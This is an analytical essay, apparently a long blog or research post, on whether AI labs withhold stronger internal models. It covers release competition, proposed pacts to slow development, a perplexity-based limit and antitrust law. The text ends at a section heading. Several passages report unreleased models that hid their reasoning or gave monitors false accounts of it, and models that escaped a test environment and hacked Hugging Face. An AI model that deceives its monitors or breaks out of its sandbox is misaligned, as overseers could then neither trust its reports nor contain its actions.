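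A proof shows that a lab has a stronger system than the one it sells, but that system may not contain a better model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it also announced a new mathematical proof about Ramsey numbers, found with the help of an internal version of GPT-5.5 running inside custom software. Customers could buy GPT-5.5 the same day, so OpenAI's advantage was mostly in how it used the model. The "research" version of Claude could be similar, for example a model close to the public one but with far more computing power for each problem.

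The delays were also not very long by late November. OpenAI revealed its model stronger than GPT-6 Astra in September, sometime after Astra went on sale on the 3rd. If that is the unreleased model Axios described on November 24, OpenAI had by then withheld it for about eight to twelve weeks after revealing it. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The case would start to count heavily against the argument if, by the spring of 2027, OpenAI still had not released its model and a rival was selling one equally strong. If no rival was, OpenAI might have a long lead, or its rivals might be withholding models too.

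### What employees told Axios

Mills reported in Axios on November 24 on the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with them. They described unreleased models that researchers found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought these problems had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate position was to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

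In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, denied that the stronger models exist.

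Given that many sources, and the proofs as public evidence, both labs very likely have models well ahead of the ones they sell. The size of the gap is much less certain, because "far more powerful" does not correspond to any number of points or months. METR's data from earlier in the autumn included two internal Anthropic models that were less than two points ahead of public ones. The gap may have grown quickly since then, which would be evidence against the argument from competition. METR's data may also have omitted the strongest models, or people alarmed by a model may overrate it.

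The report also contains some evidence for the argument. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which suggests that some of the people who know these models best expect commercial pressure to lead to their release. These employees may be wrong about their executives, but they evidently don't regard internal-only use as settled policy at either company.

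Mills cites only safety as a motive for withholding. A lab that wanted to keep a research advantage would also have good reason to cite safety, so this is weak evidence about why the models are still internal. Some of the safety problems are certainly real, though. Unreleased models caused several serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Releases in autumn 2026

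On September 12 the chief executives of leading labs called for a slower pace of development. The main releases by Anthropic and OpenAI around that date were:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
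| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 |

The dates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come from *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide from mythos.one. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Astra's launch, and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's November release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the date and price of Fable 5.2.

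The call did not visibly slow these releases. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Artificial Analysis scored it level with Astra or slightly above. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, which had come 84 days after Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In between, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

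Ten weeks is a short time to judge the call's effect. The labs had probably done much of the work on their autumn models before September 12, so a slowdown in development would affect releases only later. OpenAI's new safety requirements may still lengthen the intervals between releases in 2027. Release dates also don't measure how much each model improves, so a lab could keep the same schedule while releasing smaller improvements.

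The two companies released their flagship models in pairs, two days apart in September and eight days apart in November. No lab can train and test a frontier model in eight days, so OpenAI did not build GPT-6.2 Astra in response to Fable 5.2. At most, each company had a model nearly ready and chose when to launch it. The close release dates are consistent with release competition, but also with two labs working on similar schedules by coincidence.

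Prices are better evidence of competition. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that OpenAI's new price for Astra was the same as the price of Fable 5.2, and that both were 20% below their predecessors'. Anthropic had cut first. OpenAI's announcement also took aim at Fable 5.2 directly. In the summary by Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. (Fable 5.2's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in.)

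OpenAI may have rushed the launch. According to Keverenge, early testers complained that the new models got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Such changes are common in software, so these are only a hint that OpenAI chose the date because of a rival's launch.

OpenAI's November release mostly offered slightly better results at a lower cost. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost, and gained 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work. If OpenAI also had a far more powerful model, as Axios' sources say, it responded to Fable 5.2 without releasing that model. That would fit better with the weaker conclusion that competition sets a minimum for what a lab sells than with the claim that it forces a lab to sell its best model.

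### Abilities that both labs restrict

In these cases, no leading lab clearly kept a finished, general-purpose model from the public for more than a few months while a rival sold its equal. The labs have restricted certain abilities for much longer. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on April 7 and has never offered the full cyber abilities of its Mythos models to the general public. Seven months later, when it launched Fable 5.2, organizations still had to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had recently expanded its verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so the group with access was growing, but ordinary customers could not simply buy access.

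OpenAI put stricter filters for cyber requests on GPT-5.5 and warned that some users might find them annoying. Verified security workers could get a version with fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and organizations that defend critical infrastructure could apply for a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Anthropic and OpenAI both filter these abilities, so a customer who dislikes Anthropic's filters gains less by moving to OpenAI. The seven months are therefore weaker evidence against the argument from competition than they would be if OpenAI had been selling the same abilities to everyone. Premise 2, that the rival will release, is false for this narrow set of abilities. The companies didn't need an agreement to filter them, because each has its own reasons to avoid helping criminals, including liability and the risk of government intervention.

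The restriction also costs the developer little revenue, since Fable 5's filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch and verified organizations can still pay for the unfiltered model.

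## Agreements between labs to hold models back

Premise 2 of the argument from competition is that a rival with a comparable model will release it. This is already false for hacking abilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own reasons to keep from the general public. For it to be false for whole models, labs that each want to sell their models would have to hold back together. They could match one another's restraint without discussing it (tacit restraint), promise to hold back if others do too (conditional restraint), or sign an agreement (explicit restraint).

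### Tacit, conditional and explicit restraint

Under tacit restraint, each lab sees that its rivals are not selling their strongest models and withholds its own as long as they do. If one lab starts selling a much better model, the others can easily notice the breach and punish it by releasing theirs. But the labs have not agreed on a limit, so they cannot tell whether a rival's slightly better model is a breach or an ordinary upgrade. An outsider can end the arrangement with a single release, and the first lab to respond may look to the others as if it has broken the arrangement itself.

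Labs sometimes copy one another's restraint because it helps them recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This probably works better for outside safety testing than for withholding a profitable model, because withholding it could lower the value of the shares that recruits receive.

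Under conditional restraint, a lab announces that it will hold back if others do. The lab gives up nothing until the others act, and someone has to check that they have. If a rival breaks its side, the promise lapses and the lab goes back to competing. A lab that has made no such promise can block the arrangement if the condition requires it to hold back too. Two labs that make such promises can both keep selling while each waits for the other to hold back first, so they need a common starting date. Conditions that cover many labs are hard to meet. If five labs must all take part and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that the condition is met is only about a third.

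In an explicit agreement, the labs sign terms that set a limit on the models they sell, a way to measure it and a penalty for breaking it. Inspectors can look for breaches that rivals would miss. The penalty might be a fine, public exposure or the end of the agreement, although a court may refuse to enforce an unlawful agreement between competitors. Outsiders can still sell models above the limit, so the terms can free the signatories from it once an outsider does.

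### Pacts on development and pacts on release

A pact on development limits how far or how fast labs improve their internal models, while a pact on release limits what they sell. A development pact narrows the withheld gap, the difference between a lab's best internal model and its best public one, and a release pact widens it.

Suppose the leading labs' internal models are two months of progress ahead of their public ones, and the labs agree to release nothing better for six months. Development continues, so the gap grows to eight months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the internal models' time horizon goes from 1.5 times that of the public models to 4.7 times. The temptation to break the pact also grows, because the first lab to release would have a much better product than anyone else.

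If the labs stopped improving their internal models for six months but could still release whatever they liked, they would keep releasing what they had because they would still want customers. The gap between internal and released models would shrink toward zero. A pact on development therefore doesn't undermine premise 2, because it delays rivals' next models without giving any lab a reason to withhold a finished one.

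Labs could also agree to limit internal use, for example by not letting a new model work on AI research for some time. That would reduce what a lab gains by withholding the model and so make release more attractive.

The table sorts the main steps of 2026 by what they limit.

| Date | Step | Form | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic revises its scaling policy | Drops a unilateral promise | Development |
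| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a way to pause together | Conditional | Development |
| July 28 | Lab employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Request to government | Development, if used |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay, with replies from rivals | Mostly conditional | Development |
| September 29 | White House Accord | Explicit | Neither pace nor release |
| November 22 | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits | Proposal for explicit terms | Development |
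| November 30 | Anthropic delays training and adds a waiting period | Unilateral | Development and internal use |

### From a unilateral promise to a conditional one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. The company dropped that promise when it revised the policy in February. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

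By June, Anthropic favored a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a mechanism that would let labs and governments slow or pause development together (Quartz, 2026). The company's reason for not pausing first, cited in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), was that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

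Anthropic compared a slowdown agreement between labs to arms-control treaties on intermediate-range missiles, and said that the labs would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the proposal short on specifics. The condition is also very demanding because it requires labs in several countries to take part, so a refusal by Chinese developers could be enough to release Anthropic from any obligation.

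OpenAI slowed down alone that summer, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It paused some training, deactivated an internal research prototype involved in the attack, and cut off researchers' access to the prototype. In August it said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. But Astra went on sale on September 3, so any delay after the announcement lasted about a month at most.

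Employees of the leading labs published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports 1,224 soon afterwards. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

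The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they did not promise anything themselves. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone did, rather than a pause.

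A pact on development would need such tools far more than a pact on release, because rivals can see which models a lab sells but not which ones it trains. The signatories asked for help with the harder one, a pact on development. This fits their stated worry about AI systems that design their own successors, because labs could use those systems for research even without releasing them.

### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

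On September 3 five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with one another that third parties could verify (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wanted it immediately because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

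Nine days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes a plan with three steps. In the first step, each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's to check whether the lab keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did. In the second step, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

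Amodei's plan is mainly a pact on development. He wrote that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he did not want them to halt training. Labs would take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", which could also delay some releases. But he did not propose that labs withhold models once they had done this work.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival lab, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In the replies Berkowitz reports, none of them named a limit or a date.

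On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

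The accord is an explicit agreement, but its terms concern how each company supervises itself. A signatory could train models as fast as it liked, and release or withhold any of them, without breaking the accord. The accord's evaluators could still help a later pact by telling rivals whether a lab was keeping to a limit. By early December, the labs had announced no common limit on development or release.

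### The perplexity proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to set such a limit on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he argues that labs should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If a text has $N$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$, the model's log-perplexity is

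$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A lower score means better predictions. The text has to be new to the model, because a model trained on it may have memorized it.

OpenAI published these scores for its own models for the first time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token has risen from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, which correspond to a probability of about 50%, but he cannot predict what those abilities will be.

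OpenAI scientist Pachocki wants labs to commit to not crossing a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which is a reason for urgency. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

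This pact would restrict development, so a lab could not build a model past the limit even for its own use, but it could sell any model below it. Pachocki also wants labs to agree on how to test the most capable models by the time anyone first uses them, and that first use could come long before release.

David Manheim raised a problem with the measure the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026). He points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token and seem closer to any limit than they are.

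Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, so the negated sum in the formula is 900 for both. The first lab splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and scores 0.75. The second splits it into 1,350 tokens and scores 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second lab would have to stop, even though its model is no better.

The labs could fix this by dividing by the passage's character count, which is the same for everyone. Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that such an adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Manheim answered that a good-faith proposal would not leave rivals to explain why the rule needed correcting. All the labs would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

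A larger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of this progress.

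Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to closed labs. If it does, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might do less because labs would put more effort into later stages of training.

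Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, adds that a lab could easily worsen a model's perplexity without much harm to the abilities it cares about. Manheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Stein-Perlman also objects that labs would keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit, and could jump ahead when the pact ended. He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, require a delay before deployment. Of these ideas, only the delay resembles a pact on release.

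Whatever happens to the limit, publishing the scores makes it easier to see how far a lab's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's next internal model scores clearly better than GPT-6.2. The internal model may not be finished, so OpenAI is not necessarily withholding it. But a rival can now compare its own pretraining with OpenAI's unreleased work, at least roughly. Pachocki acknowledged that this helps competitors. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its scores too, and complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named one that labs could use instead.

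### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic went further on its own at the end of November, putting off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Parekh puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days.

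Six weeks is a substantial delay when Anthropic and OpenAI are perhaps only a month or two apart. If OpenAI doesn't slow down too, it could gain most of that time on Anthropic, though Anthropic can use some of the idle chips for other research.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller burden. Anthropic has been releasing new Fable models every 10 to 12 weeks, so the wait takes up at most about a fifth of that time. It also gives Anthropic no reason to withhold a model, because the company could sell a new model during the two weeks before it may use that model to build a successor.

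### How much time a pact could buy

Amodei argues that labs in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. Some simple arithmetic supports this. Let $L$ be the lead in months, and suppose the labs in the pact advance at a fraction $p$ of their normal speed while outsiders keep going at full speed. The outsiders catch up after

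$$t=\frac{L}{1-p}$$

months. By then the labs have made $pt$ months of normal progress, so the pact has delayed them by $t-pt=L$ months. The answer does not depend on $p$. With a four-month lead, the labs could stop completely for four months or go at half speed for eight, and would gain four months of extra time either way.

The closed labs' lead over open-weight developers, the best of which are Chinese, is probably only four to six months. In his first essay Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A pact among American labs could not gain that much time unless something else slowed developers outside the pact. This is why his plan also needs an agreement with China, and why he wants to keep export controls on chips. The US government was not eager to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause.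 You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

If the labs agreed to limit only releases, outsiders could catch up with their public models and take customers, but the labs would keep their technical lead by improving their models in private. A government that worries mainly about China therefore has less reason to oppose a pact limiting releases than one limiting development.

### The case that the labs are acting for show or advantage

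David Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but does not trust the industry to stop it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties, a power METR lacks.

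The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture". Alex Bores, one of the legislators who had asked the labs for a pact, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

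Some of the labs' later actions count against these charges. Anthropic delayed pretraining, which at least partly met Sacks's request, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI published scores that help its competitors, and Altman put off its public listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do. None of this proves that the labs would accept an agreement that required sacrifices, but it is hard to explain as publicity alone.

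The charge that a lab is seeking an advantage is more plausible for some proposed limits than for others. Suppose lab A is a month ahead of lab B. If a pact halves both labs' speed, A stays ahead, and B needs two months instead of one to reach A's current level. If the pact instead sets a fixed capability limit, A reaches it first and has to wait while B catches up. A leader should therefore prefer a limit on speed, which is what Amodei proposed, so Karpf's suspicion has some merit. Pachocki's fixed limit would disadvantage the leader more, unless the labs used uncorrected scores per token, which would make Anthropic stop too early.

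Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They may have risen for other reasons, and a few hours of trading are little evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay. But if investors reward a lab for slowing down, that weakens both the delay as evidence of sacrifice and premise 3, that a lab which holds back loses customers, capital or staff.

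## Antitrust law and joint withholding

An agreement between labs on releasing models could make premise 2 of the argument from competition false, but antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. In the United States, a lab can generally withhold a model on its own without breaking that law, but it takes a serious legal risk if it promises its rivals that it will withhold one.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

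The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law against cartels. Section 1 bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff has to show an agreement between separate companies. A company that decides alone to stop selling a product does not break section 1, even if its customers suffer.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. Two carmakers that develop an engine together, for example, might give buyers a better car than either could have built alone. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se and will not consider reasons for them. Companies that fix prices, for instance, cannot defend themselves by showing that the prices were fair.

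Agreements to limit output usually fall in this group. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) counts limits on developing a product or making it available as limits on output. Such agreements can hurt customers as much as price fixing. If three bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, bread gets more expensive even if they never discuss prices. Labs that agreed not to sell their best models would leave customers with worse ones and would have less reason to cut prices.

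In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a limit that the NCAA, which runs American college sports, had set on how many football games its members could show on television. The Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits between competitors outright, because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. It applied the more lenient rule of reason to the NCAA, since colleges cannot run a league without agreeing on some rules, but still struck down the limit. AI labs would find it hard to claim even that leniency, because a lab does not need its rivals' cooperation to sell a model.

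### Safety as a defense

Labs would defend joint withholding by saying that the products were dangerous. A professional association tried a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), after banning its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in passing the act that competition gives better results, and the Court would not let an industry decide otherwise. Felstead concludes that safety might fail as a defense even under the rule of reason.

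Labs could argue that their case differs from the engineers'. The engineers banned price competition on all their work, however safe it was, while labs could limit their restrictions to models that failed a particular test. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. The second reason is fairly weak, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better reason, but a lab would have to persuade a court that the danger is real and that no lab could deal with it alone.

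### The Alaga and Schuett scheme

According to Felstead, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Under their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and try to reduce the risk. They resume work once the models meet safety thresholds they set in advance.

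Labs could run this scheme with different degrees of commitment, and Felstead argues that their legal risk rises with how firmly they commit.

| Version | What a lab commits to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests every lab's models and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test stops another lab's work |
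| Formal agreement | A promise to the other labs to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |

Labs that use a shared auditor promise nothing to one another directly, but each signs its contract knowing that the others have signed similar ones and that the contracts are useful only if all the labs sign. US courts have found conspiracies in similar arrangements, where competitors dealt only with a common go-between. An auditor that only tested models and published the results would be much safer legally, because each lab could decide for itself what to do if its model failed.

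To be effective, an agreement to withhold models needs commitment, notice to the other labs, verification, and consequences for a lab that breaks its word, because a lab is more tempted to break the agreement when punishment comes late. These features also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists, since the plaintiff can show a jury every inspection report and every written warning to a rival.

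### A pact on release alone

The Alaga and Schuett scheme stops work on a model. A pact that only restricted release would let that work continue, and it would probably be harder to defend in court because a lab would have to explain why a model was too dangerous for customers but safe enough for its own staff. The lab could explain this for a model that is good at hacking, because the danger comes from criminals who might buy access. It would struggle to explain it for a model that hides its reasoning or escapes from test environments, because such a model is at least as dangerous inside the lab.

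Harm to customers is easier to prove when labs agree to withhold finished models than when they agree to slow research. A plaintiff can point to a specific product that customers could not buy, whereas nobody can say for certain which models the labs would have built without a slowdown. Withholding would also free chips for the labs' own research, so a court might suspect that they had agreed to it for profit.

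A court's view of a release pact would depend heavily on its terms. If labs agree not to sell any model that fails a specific test for helping with biological weapons until they fix the problem, the pact looks like a safety standard, and a court might well apply the rule of reason. An agreement to sell nothing better than today's models for six months looks like a cartel. But the narrower pact would keep few models off the market, because labs could meet its standard with filters like those on Fable 5. The pacts with the best chance in court would therefore also leave the smallest gap between internal and public models.

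Legal risk can also make a pact not worth keeping. In the repeated version of the worked example, each lab earns 5 per round if both withhold and 4 if both release, while a lab that breaks the pact earns 7 once. Let $c$ be the expected legal cost of each round in which a lab keeps the pact, and suppose that a lab avoids any further cost by leaving. Keeping the pact is then better if

$$\frac{5-c}{1-\delta} \geq 7+\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \geq \frac{2+c}{3},$$

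where $\delta$ is the weight a lab puts on the next round. With no legal cost the threshold is 2/3, as before. A cost of 0.5 raises it to 0.83, and at a cost of 1 even a perfectly patient lab gains nothing from the pact, because withholding together earns only 1 more per round than releasing together.

The damages in a real case could be large but bearable. A plaintiff who wins under the Sherman Act gets three times the proven loss. If a pact made Anthropic's products worth 2% less for six months, its customers would lose about $680 million at the third quarter's rate of sales, and a court would triple this to about $2 billion. Anthropic's cash and credit would cover that many times over. The damages would be higher if the products lost more value or if the judgment covered several labs' customers, since each member of a cartel can be liable for all the damage the cartel did. Felstead expects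 a lab's lawyers to worry as much about years of litigation as about damages, including follow-on class actions and suits by state attorneys general, and thinks this could stop labs from signing even an agreement that might survive in court.

### Labs that watch and match one another

Labs can avoid most of this risk by matching one another's restraint without an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the customers had described similar behavior without enough facts to suggest an agreement, and each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI probably do not violate antitrust law when each restricts its models' hacking abilities for its own reasons.

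When labs withhold whole models, their separate reasons may be less obvious. Courts allow companies to knowingly copy their rivals, but they look for further signs of an agreement. One sign is behavior that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. In the worked example, a lab with a small gain from internal use could earn more by releasing alone, so if it keeps withholding, a plaintiff can point to that as evidence of an agreement. A lab with a large gain can argue that it would have withheld whatever its rival did. Matching a rival's withholding is therefore legally safest for labs that would have withheld anyway.

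A lab that publicly promises to hold back a model if its rivals do takes more antitrust risk than one that says nothing. The promise is something like an offer, and a rival that responds by holding back has arguably accepted it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law together with the Justice Department, can also act against an offer that nobody accepts. In 2006 it accused Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with stock analysts to propose an end to a price war with its only rival, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so has a similar form, though it concerned safety rather than prices.

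Antitrust law creates a problem for labs that want to stop racing. If each lab expects the others to release, public pledges are one of the few ways to change that expectation. But a clearer pledge, which reassures rivals more, is also more useful as evidence in an antitrust case against the lab that made it.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the development of their AI, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. *The AI slowdown pact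 is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Dario Amodei's September 12 essay was the offer, and his rivals' replies that day were the acceptance. They trace the coordination to the July open letter from the labs' employees, which mentioned the competitive pressure on labs not to slow down alone.

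Amodei also wrote in his essay that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The next day, Stan reports, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that no waiver exists, that the request for one shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without it shows intent.

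The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake. According to Huamani, they also accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The public statements probably don't amount to an agreement to slow down. Amodei's rivals mostly endorsed a general idea without agreeing on terms. The July letter is weak evidence because it asked for government action, and US courts generally don't hold companies liable under antitrust law for jointly lobbying the government. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests direct contact between the labs. But labs can work together on safety testing without agreeing to improve their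 products more slowly.

The plaintiffs may also find it hard to prove harm. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing better models after Amodei's essay, and cut the prices of their flagships in November. The plaintiffs would have to show that without an agreement the models would have been better, cheaper or released earlier. Harm would be easier to prove in a suit against a pact restricting releases, because subscribers could name the finished model they could not buy.

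News outlets do not seem to have reported any ruling by early December, when the suit was less than three months old. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit may make executives more careful about what they say in public. Such caution would not stop labs from quietly matching one another, but it could discourage an open agreement with limits that outsiders can check.

### The dispute over an exemption

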